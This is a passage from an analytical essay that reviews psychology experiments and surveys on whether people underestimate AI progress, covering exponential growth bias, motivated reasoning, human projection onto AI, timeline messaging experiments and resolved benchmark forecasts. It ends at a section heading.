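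Proportional errors are a fairer test, and they did get worse. At 50% growth, the median errors imply typical guesses of about $40 for year 20, when the correct answer is $3,325, and about $135 for year 40, when the correct answer is $11 million. In Levy and Tasoff's formula, these guesses correspond to an accuracy of about 0.4 over 20 years and 0.25 over 40. The median for Levy and Tasoff's own participants, who could use calculators, was 0.6.

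Meikle writes in his discussion that at 100% growth, the average guess for year 20 was about a third of the correct balance. The median error of $1.03 million implies a much larger underestimate, with the typical participant guessing only about 2% of the correct balance. A few enormous guesses can raise the average that far above the typical guess.

These errors are large, but they concern a bank deposit. Meikle describes his research as the first to examine exponential growth bias in the context of technological progress, but participants in the six studies never had to project AI progress from a given growth rate. The link between misjudging compound growth and expecting little from AI is therefore an inference. A researcher could test it by asking the same people both kinds of question and checking whether those who are worst at estimating compound growth also expect the least from AI.

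The time spans are also much longer than those in most arguments about AI timelines. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows by 700% a year, faster than any rate in Study 3, but people mostly disagree about whether this will last for another two or five years. Nobody needs to forecast forty years of such growth accurately. Meikle acknowledges that people who forecast technology can do the calculation.

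### Unwelcome conclusions

The other three studies concern motivated reasoning. In Study 4, 802 participants supplied their own premises. They read a definition of intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, then chose whether humans or computers were more intelligent, and whether by a factor of 100, 1,000 or a million. Next they chose whether computers become 1%, 25%, 50%, 100% or 250% more intelligent each year. Meikle showed them what their two answers implied for 50 years later and asked how much they agreed with that conclusion, on a scale from 1 to 7. Another group answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of humans.

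In his example, a participant says that humans are 1,000 times more intelligent than computers and that computers improve by 50% a year. Computers start at a thousandth of the human level, and each year multiplies their intelligence by 1.5. After 17 years they have improved by a factor of about 985, which almost closes the gap. After 50 years, the ratio of computer to human intelligence is

$$\frac{1.5^{50}}{1{,}000} \approx 638{,}000$$

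Meikle rounded this to 600,000. If the same participant had chosen a growth rate of 25%, computers would end up 70 times more intelligent than humans, and at 100%, more than a trillion times.

Participants agreed slightly less with the implications when they concerned humans (an average of 4.29) than when they concerned chimpanzees (4.54), a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. The gap was wider among the 318 people who had chosen growth rates of 50% or more (4.31 versus 4.89, or a little over a third of a standard deviation).

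The comparison is more meaningful in the smaller group, who chose growth rates of 50% or more, because every combination of answers at those rates puts computers ahead after 50 years. A participant who put humans 1,000 times ahead and chose 1% growth would still have humans about 600 times ahead by then, so the implication she rated was not unwelcome. However, participants chose their growth rates after answering a question about humans or chimpanzees, so the fast-growth groups in the two versions may have differed in other ways.

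Even when the comparison was with humans, the average rating was above the scale's midpoint of 4, meaning that participants mildly agreed that computers would become vastly more intelligent than people. Meikle's summary, that people accept a rate of progress and then reject what follows from it, therefore overstates their resistance.

Those who disagreed may have had good reasons. They had estimated how fast computers improve each year, but had not said that this rate would hold for 50 years. Someone who sees the figure of 638,000 may also decide that her estimate of 50% was careless, and it is reasonable to give up a premise that has an absurd implication. Meikle suggests that participants may not have thought human and computer intelligence could be compared on one scale.

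These doubts apply to chimpanzees too, so they explain why agreement was lukewarm but not why it was lower for humans. Meikle attributes the difference to a desire to remain superior, though he did not measure how participants felt about being overtaken. Another explanation is that chimpanzees are easier to surpass. A participant who distrusts the arithmetic and relies on her general impression will find it more believable that computers will outdo a chimpanzee than a human, whatever she wants to be true. To rule this out, Meikle would have needed to include a comparison with something as capable as humans that participants would not mind seeing overtaken.

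Study 5 varied how pleasant the future sounded. Its 639 participants saw four statements about technology in a neutral, good or bad version. They wrote a paragraph about how they would feel if each statement were true, and then rated the statements. One neutral statement was that by 2040 the only cars on the road would be self-driving. The good version added that people could then sleep, eat or watch films in their cars, and the bad version added that humans would no longer be allowed to drive.

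Average agreement was 4.16 for the neutral versions, 4.15 for the good ones and 3.66 for the bad ones. The drop for bad consequences was about 0.4 standard deviations, the largest effect in the three studies, and participants' general optimism did not explain it.

Adding good consequences to a statement did not raise agreement with it, as it should have if people believe what they want to believe. One thing weakens this evidence against wishful thinking. A statement with an added consequence is less likely to be true, because both parts have to be true, so agreement should have fallen a little. Wishful thinking may have offset that drop.

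A more serious problem is that the bad consequences may be less likely than the good ones. If a car drives itself, its passengers can sleep in it, but banning human driving requires a new law. In another pair of statements, computers outdo people at everything by 2080, which lets them tackle problems like world hunger in the good version and govern people in the bad one. Someone might expect equally powerful computers in both cases but think the bad version much less likely, because people would have to let the computers govern.

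So a participant can reject a bad version without underestimating AI. An economist who is certain that computers will be able to do most human tasks by 2060 may still expect new jobs to appear, and so disagree that mass unemployment will follow. Her answer would count in Study 5 as evidence of motivated reasoning about technological progress. Asking participants first what computers will be able to do, and then what will follow, would have separated the two judgements.

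Meikle finds further support in a 2018 Gallup poll, in which most Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs but not their own. That looks like wishful thinking about oneself. But nearly three-quarters of respondents expected AI to cause a net loss of jobs, so they accepted an unwelcome forecast about the country. The claim that people resist believing in fast AI progress is about forecasts of that kind.

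In Study 6, Meikle tested whether people underestimate exponential growth even more when they dislike where it leads, as he expected. The 909 participants read an estimate that by 2018 computers would help humans with, or replace them in, 50,000 of the 125 million jobs in the United States. The number would then rise by 50,000 jobs a year, by 10% a year or by 50% a year. In the scenarios, help led to abundance and time for hobbies, while replacement led to unemployment and poverty. Participants rated the claim that computers would help with, or replace humans in, essentially all jobs by a certain date.

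Participants agreed more with the good future (4.09) than with the bad one (3.48). They also agreed more when growth was slow (3.99) than when it was intermediate (3.76) or fast (3.63). But the gap between good and bad futures did not reliably widen as growth got faster (*p* = 0.28 for the interaction). Meikle suggests that a larger sample might have revealed an interaction. That is possible, but any interaction was too small to distinguish from chance with about 150 people in each of the six groups.

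The comparison between good and bad futures has the same weakness as Study 5. The bad version also described more capable AI, since replacing a worker takes more ability than helping one.

The comparison between growth rates is even harder to interpret because each rate came with a different date. Computers would reach all jobs in 4516 at 50,000 jobs a year, in 2101 at 10% growth, and in 2055 at 50% growth. Anyone who thinks that computers will do essentially all jobs by 2055 must also think that they will have done so by 4516, so even unbiased people should agree less with the claim about 2055.

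The date mattered surprisingly little. Setting it 2,461 years later raised agreement by about a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Participants seem to have judged whether the described world was believable and paid little attention to when it would arrive. If so, we can learn very little about people's AI timelines from agreement ratings of this kind, including those in Study 5, where every statement contained a date.

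The date for fast growth was also wrong. Starting from 50,000 jobs in 2018, 50% annual growth would cover all 125 million by about 2038. A participant who calculated this correctly would have found the claim about 2055 too cautious by 17 years. But Meikle supplied the dates, so participants did not have to calculate them, and the study could not detect errors in compounding.

In 2024, Meikle and Bryan Bonner, who had chaired his dissertation committee, again argued that both biases lead people to misjudge AI, in *Unaware and Unaccepting*, a six-page article in *Technology, Mind, and Behavior*. The University of Kansas summary mentions two experiments with several hundred American participants, and reports that people rejected unwelcome implications even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. Study 4 had the same design, but the summary's sample question, about a future with AI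 as intelligent as humans, is not in the dissertation, which suggests that at least some of the data are new. The summary gives no effect sizes, and a repeat of Study 4 would still need to account for chimpanzees being easier to surpass than humans.

### Expecting AI to find hard what people find hard

People can also misjudge AI even when they make no error about growth and don't care how the future turns out. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested for what they call human projection, the assumption that tasks people find difficult are also difficult for AI.

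The assumption affects what people learn from watching an AI succeed or fail. Suppose a user thinks an AI is equally likely to be strong or weak. She expects a strong AI to solve 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and a weak AI to solve 70% of easy problems and 20% of hard ones. If the AI fails an easy problem, the chance that it is strong falls from 50% to 14%, because a weak AI would fail six times as often. If it fails a hard problem, the chance falls only to 33%. Solving a hard problem raises the chance from 50% to 75%, but solving an easy one raises it only to 58%.

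This is a sensible way to judge a maths student, but it misleads when the problems that are easy for people differ from those that are easy for the AI. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT passed a business school exam yet miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry". Users will expect too much of ChatGPT if they see only the exam result, and too little if they see only the miscount.

Dreyfuss and Raux collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. They measured how hard each one was for people by the share of online participants who got it wrong, and gave the problems to ChatGPT 3.5. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, but it did worse than people on the problems people found easy. Overall, its success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. The model was already old when the paper appeared, and Dreyfuss and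 Raux do not present its scores as typical of the best AI systems. They needed a system that struggled with different problems than people did.

In the first experiment, 911 participants predicted ChatGPT's performance and 222 predicted a randomly chosen person's. Participants were paid for accuracy. Each one estimated the chance of success on one problem, learned whether ChatGPT (or the person) had solved a different one, and then revised the estimate.

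Participants thought ChatGPT was less likely to solve problems that were harder for people. The relationship was about half as strong as for predictions about another person (a coefficient of −0.32 against −0.65), so participants did not treat ChatGPT exactly like a human. But someone who knew how ChatGPT performed on these problems would have ignored how hard they were for people. Participants also revised their estimates as the theory predicts, lowering them more after a failure on a problem that was easy for people and raising them more after a success on a hard one.

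In the next experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a human or to an AI, and after each one they learned whether their choice had solved it. Each problem was either blue or green. Humans solved 78% of the blue problems and 23% of the green ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. At the end, participants chose who would do ten more problems of each colour. The best plan was to give the blue problems to humans and the green ones to the AI, for an expected 14.4 correct answers. Using only the AI would yield 13.2, and using only humans 10.1.

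Dreyfuss and Raux's model predicts that people who project will not settle on the mixed plan. Once they see the AI beat humans on green problems, they conclude that it has more ability and so must also be better on the blue ones. To vary how much people projected, the researchers gave 59 participants an AI with a name and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The other 58 used the same AI, presented as a neutral "black box".

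After 60 rounds of feedback, 34% of participants with the humanlike AI still overestimated it and gave it all the problems, compared with 15% of those with the black box. The best plan was to divide the work, and most participants learned to do so, including 73% of the black box group and 55% of the humanlike AI group, even though the latter projected more. The samples were small.

The field study found an error in the opposite direction. It used Dewey, an AI chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and child-rearing on the website ParentData. Dewey's answers are mostly very useful, but it sometimes misunderstands a question. Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of real conversations in which users had asked the same thing in different words and received answers that parents rated as equally useless, but one answer was a more understandable mistake than the other. They give the hypothetical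 example of someone who asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where in the car to install the seat doesn't help, but it is at least about car seats, while advice on the best brand of baby food is just as useless and much stranger.

In the experiment, 451 parents or expectant parents saw the chatbot Dewey make understandable mistakes, and 454 saw it make strange ones. The strange mistakes lowered participants' estimates of Dewey's performance by 80% more than the understandable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to articles about parenting. Among those who had seen the strange mistakes, 39% chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Only about 6 people (1.3%) in the strange-mistakes group and 15 (3.3%) in the other group actually used it.

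Dreyfuss and Raux conclude that people rejected Dewey, a good chatbot, because its mistakes were unlike a human's. A person who recommended baby food to someone shopping for a car seat would probably be a poor adviser on everything else, but the same mistake is much weaker evidence that Dewey is. Some caution about Dewey would still be reasonable, since participants saw only its failures. A parent who can't predict how a chatbot will go wrong may also prefer an article, even if the chatbot is right more often.

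Projection can also produce both errors in sequence. In an appendix, Dreyfuss and Raux consider a technology that improves over time. People who project start using it later than they should, because its failures on easy tasks make it look incompetent. Once they adopt it, they use it too widely, giving it tasks that humans still do better. People surveyed at the start would therefore underestimate AI, while those surveyed later would overestimate it.

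None of these experiments asked how fast AI will improve, but projection could affect forecasts too. Someone who thinks AI must master easy tasks before hard ones will see a robot that can't fold laundry and conclude that AI scientists are a long way off. Others could misread METR's chart, which ranks tasks by how long they take people. If an AI completes half the software tasks that take a programmer 12 hours, they might assume it can also complete half of a lawyer's 12-hour tasks.

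## Experiments that tell people advanced AI may come soon

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave Americans different dates for when advanced AI might arrive. The dates made little difference to how much people worried or which policies they supported. If people underestimate AI because nobody has told them how soon it might arrive, then telling them should have changed their minds.

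### One forecast with three dates

Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults. Three randomly chosen groups read a short text in which experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The predicted arrival year of this "transformative AI" was 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. A control group saw no date.

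Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated their worry about losing work and their support for several policies, including job retraining, limits on automation and a universal basic income.

According to the abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for any of these policies. When Menon and Zhang combined the three groups, they found that reading a forecast with any date raised concern about technological unemployment but did not change policy preferences. UC Merced's longer account, *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), adds that participants who read about rapid AI development expected automation somewhat sooner, but that the dates did not meaningfully change when they expected job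 losses. It also reports that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss.

This last result is odd because a 40-year-old in 2024 will be 76 in 2060 and has little reason to fear for her own job. The researchers suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a date two years away.

This result may also be due to chance. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people, and a group had to differ from the control group by about 0.11 standard deviations for the difference to be significant. Suppose the 2060 text raised worry by 0.12 standard deviations and the 2026 text by 0.08. Only the 2060 text would have a significant effect, but the difference between the two texts would be far too small to be significant. UC Merced reports that people who read about imminent breakthroughs were not significantly more alarmed than those who read about distant ones.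 Small differences would also explain why the same article reports both that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious and that only the 2060 text had a significant effect.

The experiment was large enough to rule out a big effect. With groups of 610, it had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between any two dates. In Meikle's Study 5, adding bad consequences to a forecast lowered agreement by about 0.4. If moving the date from 2060 to 2026 had had an effect that large, Menon and Zhang would almost certainly have detected it.

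### Why nearer dates were supposed to be more alarming

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, which holds that people think more abstractly about things that seem distant. In one experiment, the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope asked students to describe everyday activities that would take place either tomorrow or next year. The students tended to describe the purpose of next year's activities and how they would carry out tomorrow's.

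Similarly, a legal clerk who reads that AI could replace her in 2060 might think vaguely about the future of work, but if the date is 2026, she might think about her rent. Since a missed rent payment is easier to picture and more frightening, the theory seems to predict that nearer dates will worry people more and make them more eager for government action.

The prediction failed here, but it depends on several steps that the theory doesn't guarantee. Participants have to believe the date, picture the job losses more concretely as a result, be frightened by that picture, and think that a government policy would help. In this experiment, the first step mostly failed, because the dates participants read hardly changed the dates they expected. If the legal clerk reads "2026" and still thinks that AI will replace her in 2045, the event is no closer for her than before, so the theory doesn't predict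 that she will worry more.

*Effects of psychological distance on mental abstraction*, a paper on tests of construal level theory in 27 countries and regions, explains that the theory also treats improbable events as distant. A forecast for 2026 is close in time, but it still counts as distant if readers find it far-fetched. The theory could therefore fit greater worry in either the 2060 group or the 2026 group, which makes it a poor guide to how a nearer date will affect people who doubt it.

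Even the link between time and abstract thinking is less certain than the theory's popularity suggests. Sánchez, Coleman and Ledgerwood point out in *Does temporal distance influence abstraction?* that psychologists had not yet estimated the theory's basic effects precisely with large samples. The experiment with American workers is therefore better evidence about persuasion than about the theory, and it shows that giving people an early date for advanced AI is not enough to alarm them.

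### Four explanations for the small effects

Menon and Zhang conclude that Americans' beliefs about automation are "stubborn", which suggests that people resisted the message, as the claim of bias would predict. A teacher who reads that AI could replace her by 2026 might dismiss the forecast because she doesn't want it to be true (motivated reasoning), or revise her own estimate too little (slow updating).

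She might also have no strong feelings about the forecast but distrust the experts who made it. They predicted that within about two years AI could replace people in jobs as different as nursing and software engineering. It was reasonable to doubt this, and in late 2026 schools and hospitals still depend on human teachers and nurses.

Another possibility is that people learned nothing new from the forecast. In a 2023 survey of the American public, *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found a median guess of two years until AGI and five years until human-level AI, excluding respondents who said it would never happen. Someone who already expected human-level AI by 2028 would have no reason to be alarmed by a forecast of 2030.

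Finally, people's policy views may not depend on when advanced AI arrives. Someone who opposes a basic income because she thinks people should work for their money may oppose it whether automation comes in 2026 or 2060.

These explanations predict different results, at least when each operates alone:

| Explanation | Own estimate after reading "2026" | Own estimate after reading "2060" | Policy support |
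|---|---|---|---|
| People resist unwelcome forecasts | Hardly moves | Moves later if they had expected AI sooner | Hardly changes |
| People distrust the experts | Hardly moves | Hardly moves | Hardly changes |
| People already expected AI soon | Hardly moves | Moves later | Falls, if anything |
| Policy views don't depend on dates | Can move earlier | Can move later | Doesn't change |

The design is best at testing whether people already expected AI soon. The control group's estimates show what participants believed when they weren't given a date. If most of them expected automation within a few years, the 2060 text should have reassured them, but it raised worry. So expecting AI soon can't be the whole explanation, although it may explain why some people were unmoved. The researchers acknowledge that their survey cannot track how any one person's views change.

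Resistance and distrust are much harder to separate. Both would leave people's estimates unchanged after they read "2026", and Menon and Zhang say they did not test how the credibility of expert forecasts affected the results. The word "stubborn" therefore doesn't explain why the estimates stayed the same. A follow-up could tell some participants that the date came from a company that sells AI and tell others that it came from independent economists. If only the second group changed its estimates, distrust would be the better explanation. Testing for motivated reasoning would require a separate experiment that changes only how welcome the forecast is.

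It is also hard to tell from this experiment whether policy views depend on when people expect advanced AI, because participants hardly changed their estimates. However, they became more concerned about unemployment without becoming more supportive of the policies.

Other studies also find only a loose connection between how threatened people feel and what they want governments to do. Zhang found in three earlier experiments, described in Berkman Klein Center's *No rage against machines* (2019), that making people more aware of workplace automation did not increase support for policies to prepare workers for it. By contrast, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) found in an experiment with 1,041 working-age British adults that direct experience of generative AI made people more supportive of progressive social policy, even though it did not make them feel more at risk and improved their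 opinion of the technology. The researchers infer that participants were thinking more about society than about their own jobs.

Party loyalty also matters for views on AI policy. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected officials in counties, towns and townships. Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most effects of AI, but Democrats were more supportive of regulation. Only 24% of all officials thought a universal basic income would be beneficial, while 76% favoured retraining.

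But officials' policy views did change after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 officials in spring 2022, before the release, and 504 in spring 2023, after it. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans it rose from 43% to 68%. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. This was a repeated survey, not an experiment. It did not vary what officials heard about the speed of AI, and Hatz and colleagues note that they can't rule out other influences in the same period. Still, the changes are large, and months of using ChatGPT and reading about it in the news may well persuade people more than a single paragraph saying when advanced AI may arrive.

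### Changing the message instead of the date

Only Menon and Zhang's experiment varied just what people were told about the speed of AI progress. Others varied what people read about AI's effects, which can show whether people reject bad news about AI in general.

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024 for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. They randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of three statements by a fictitious politician. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised both kinds of policy.

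In the control group, 64% of respondents wanted politicians to intervene. This table shows how much each statement changed people's answers, in percentage points:

| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Gave job losses as a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

The pessimistic statement had larger effects than the optimistic one, which suggests that people don't generally reject bad news about AI. People also responded more when a statement went against their initial attitude to the technology, the opposite of what one would expect if they were defending their existing views. However, someone who already expects mass unemployment can't become much more pessimistic, so part of this pattern may only reflect how far people's views could still shift.

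These answers are limited evidence of what participants believed. Participants who had just read about job losses may have mentioned them because the topic was fresh in their minds. Each statement also combined a forecast with a political promise, and people may have liked the promise without believing the forecast.

All three statements, including the optimistic one, had similar effects, slightly increasing support for redistribution, education policies and constraints on big technology companies. Menon and Zhang's combined result also showed that raising the subject had some effect regardless of the details, since their participants became more concerned after reading a forecast with any date.

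Battiston and colleagues also let participants choose among an optimistic, a balanced and a pessimistic petition. In the control group, 17% were willing to sign the pessimistic petition, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one. Only about 3% of the whole sample publicly signed a petition on Change.org, but 52% of those who did chose the balanced one. This resembles the compromise effect, though perhaps only superficially. The balanced petition's popularity doesn't show that people prefer forecasts of moderate speed, because the petition was a compromise between promoting AI and protecting workers from it. The public signers were also just a few hundred unusually motivated people, some of whom had just read the balanced statement.

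Reassuring information can also change people's beliefs about automation. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, found that most respondents in the United States and Germany saw digital technology and automation as a major threat to employment. Those who were given scientific information about the likely effects became less concerned, although the response depended on their prior beliefs. The strong response to the pessimistic statement makes it less likely that people accept reassurance and resist warnings. A simpler explanation is that a summary of research on automation is more credible than a prediction that AI could replace nurses within two years.

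Experts might respond differently because they can judge the arguments for themselves. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. They rated nine statements about AI before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts:

- an excerpt in which the AI researcher Stuart Russell summarises his fears about AI that pursues the wrong goals
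- a warning about several new technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy
- a vivid scenario of the near future from *Situational Awareness*, by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a news article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor the risk of human extinction.

Aschenbrenner's text comes closest to telling experts that advanced AI may arrive soon, but it differs from the others in much more than its predicted timeline. An expert who changed her mind after reading it might have responded to the vivid writing or to the dangers it describes. Russell's text has the advantage of a famous author, so comparing the texts doesn't isolate the effect of their arguments either.

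The statement most relevant to speed was "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", where AGI meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Before the readings, 42% agreed. Academics agreed much more than AI safety researchers did, with average ratings of 3.18 and 1.86 on a five-point scale. But the statement combines a forecast with a judgement about what deserves worry. A researcher who expects AGI in 30 years may still disagree with it because they think preparation should start now.

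The study is also small, with about 28 readers per text, so even a moderate difference between texts could go undetected. And because experts rated the same nine statements twice in one survey, some may have repeated their earlier answers to appear consistent. Unchanged ratings after a few minutes of reading are weak evidence of bias, especially if the expert had already considered the argument.

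A more recent experiment may help explain why merely raising the subject of AI seems to matter. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned to survey 1,500 people between 16 and 27 June 2026. The registration, last updated on 18 June, lists no results. Participants would watch a video about how technology can replace workers, how it can make them more productive, or an unrelated topic in economics. The videos vary the economic explanation people hear, not how soon AI will arrive. Independently of the video, half of the participants would see the phrase "Thinking about the advances in AI tools…" before the questions about jobs and policy. Comparing the two halves would show how much a bare reminder of AI changes people's answers. Menon and Zhang's comparison between the control group and the groups given the three dates cannot separate this effect from that of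 the forecast itself.

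## Forecasts of AI progress checked against events

The experiments don't show whether people's forecasts of AI are too slow. Resolved forecasts, whose outcomes are known, can show this, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists a lack of them among the field's main weaknesses. Most resolved forecasts are about benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. MATH consists of competition problems for high school students, MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, and QuALITY of questions about long texts.

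The forecasters in this table include users of Hypermind and Metaculus, two forecasting websites, and participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Some XPT participants were superforecasters, people selected for their excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. "Too slow" means that AI did more than the forecasters expected, or did it sooner.

| Forecasters | Made in | Target | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
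|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any human work | By 1985 | Not reached | Too fast |
| 352 AI researchers | 2016 | 32 milestones | A date for each | By June 2023, 6 early, 6 overdue | Mixed |
| Metaculus users | 2019 onwards | 69 questions about AI | Various | No overall lean | Mixed |
| Hypermind users | 2021 | Best MATH score, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too slow |
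| Hypermind users | 2021 | Best MMLU score, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too slow |
| Hypermind users | 2021 | Recognising images altered to fool AI, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% | Too fast |
| Hypermind users | 2022 | Best MMLU score, June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% | Too slow |
| About 740 AI researchers | 2022 | The same 32 milestones | A date for each | By June 2023, 9 early, none due | Too slow |
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | Scores that AI reached on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY | 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% likely | Reached | Too slow |
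| XPT experts | 2022 | The same scores | 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% likely | Reached | Too slow |
| XPT superforecasters; experts | 2022 | Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3%; 8.6% likely | Reached in July 2025 | Too slow |
| AI Digest respondents | Around New Year 2025 | Best score on SWE-bench Verified (software problems), end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too fast |
| AI Digest respondents | Around New Year 2025 | Best score on Cybench (hacking tasks), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too slow |
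| AI Digest respondents | Around New Year 2025 | Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too slow |
| Authors of the scenario *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Measures of AI progress in 2025 | The scenario's pace | About 65% of that pace | Too fast |
| Expert panel | Late 2025 | Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Too slow |
| Expert panel | Spring 2026 | Longest 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Still open |

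Most of the rows say "too slow", but several of them record the same surprise.

### The MATH and MMLU contest

In 2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt paid for a forecasting contest on Hypermind. At the time, the best AI systems scored 6.9% on the MATH benchmark. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any model would score above 20% by June 2022. Google's Minerva scored 50.3%.

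The forecasters had some reason to expect slow progress. The paper that introduced MATH reported that scores rose very slowly as models got bigger, and argued that substantial progress would require better algorithms. Steinhardt expected less progress than the Hypermind users did, and he believes most of his colleagues expected even less.

The size of the miss was also partly luck, because the Minerva paper appeared on the day the question closed. A day earlier, the record was still about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high. Because a record can never fall, a forecast of 12.7% could be at most 6 points too high but as much as 87 points too low. On a new and difficult test, the largest errors will nearly always be underestimates of progress.

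*AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares three sets of forecasts for June 2023, from Hypermind, Metaculus and Steinhardt himself. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell within all three expected ranges, but the MMLU result fell far outside Hypermind's. Steinhardt had pointed out in July 2022 that combining the methods of two existing models should already give about 74% on MMLU, more than Hypermind's median for the following year. Forecasters who had read the research could have avoided this error without thinking about growth.

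In a comment on the post, a participant also blames the website. As he remembers it, Hypermind limited how widely people could spread their probabilities and showed them the current score, which may have led uninformed forecasters to predict something close to that score.

Steinhardt's own forecasts improved within a year. The MATH result was slightly lower than he had expected (at the 41st percentile of his forecast), and the MMLU result was slightly higher (at the 66th). Two results are too few to prove that he had become unbiased. But if he underestimated progress in 2021 because he found it hard to believe in, one surprise was enough to correct the error.

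### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the XPT, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics, and tried to change one another's minds. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* confirms the low probabilities in the table for MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. Across those three tests and the Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

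Forecasters in the same tournament overestimated progress in climate technology, which is evidence against a general resistance to believing in fast technological change. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

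Experts expected more progress than superforecasters on all of these questions, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about the climate. Their better record on AI may therefore reflect optimism about their own fields as much as superior knowledge. The pattern would also fit wishful thinking, since most people would welcome cheap clean hydrogen and many are afraid of AI. But it would look the same if companies had invested more in language models, and less in carbon capture, than anyone expected.

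Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. People who have learned from such questions that the world usually stays much the same will do well in most tournaments but badly at forecasting AI benchmarks, because they will underestimate AI progress even if they have no feelings about it.

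### Three surprises or one?

It is tempting to combine the superforecasters' three low probabilities. If the results on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY were independent, the probability of all three would be

$$0.093 \times 0.072 \times 0.201 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%, one chance in 740. The same calculation for the experts gives 2.3%, or one chance in 43. On these figures, the superforecasters' view of AI looks hopelessly wrong.

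But the results were not independent, because a better language model will usually score higher on all three tests. In June 2023, for example, GPT-4 held the record on MMLU, and a version of GPT-4 with extra training in mathematics held the record on MATH.

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that language models will improve very quickly. If they do, she gives each of the three results a 70% chance, and if they don't, she gives each one 3%. Her probability for any single result is then

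$$0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.03 = 0.097$$

or 9.7%, which is close to what the superforecasters said about MATH. Her probability for all three together is

$$0.1 \times 0.7^3 + 0.9 \times 0.03^3 \approx 0.034$$

or 3.4%. Multiplying 9.7% by itself three times would have given 0.09%, which is too low by a factor of nearly 40. She was wrong about one thing, the speed of language models, and the three tests each recorded it.

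We don't know how closely the superforecasters thought the three results were connected. The probability of all three can't be higher than the 7.2% they gave the least likely one, so if they saw any positive connection, their combined probability was between one in 740 and one in 14. Giving a one-in-14 chance to something that then happens is a bad miss, but careful forecasters who answer dozens of questions should expect a few.

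Forecasters may have underestimated every benchmark at once partly because they expected too little spending on training, since anyone who expects small budgets will also expect weak models. Both groups in the XPT predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost only about $100 million to $180 million. Planned Obsolescence called this a massive underestimate in 2023 and expected the largest run to pass $1 billion by 2025.

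According to a reader who looked up the details, the experts first forecast much higher spending, but discussion with the other participants led them to lower their figures towards the more moderate view. Exponential growth bias might explain the low forecasts, but the experts hadn't miscalculated at first, or at least not as badly.

### The expert panel of 2025 and 2026

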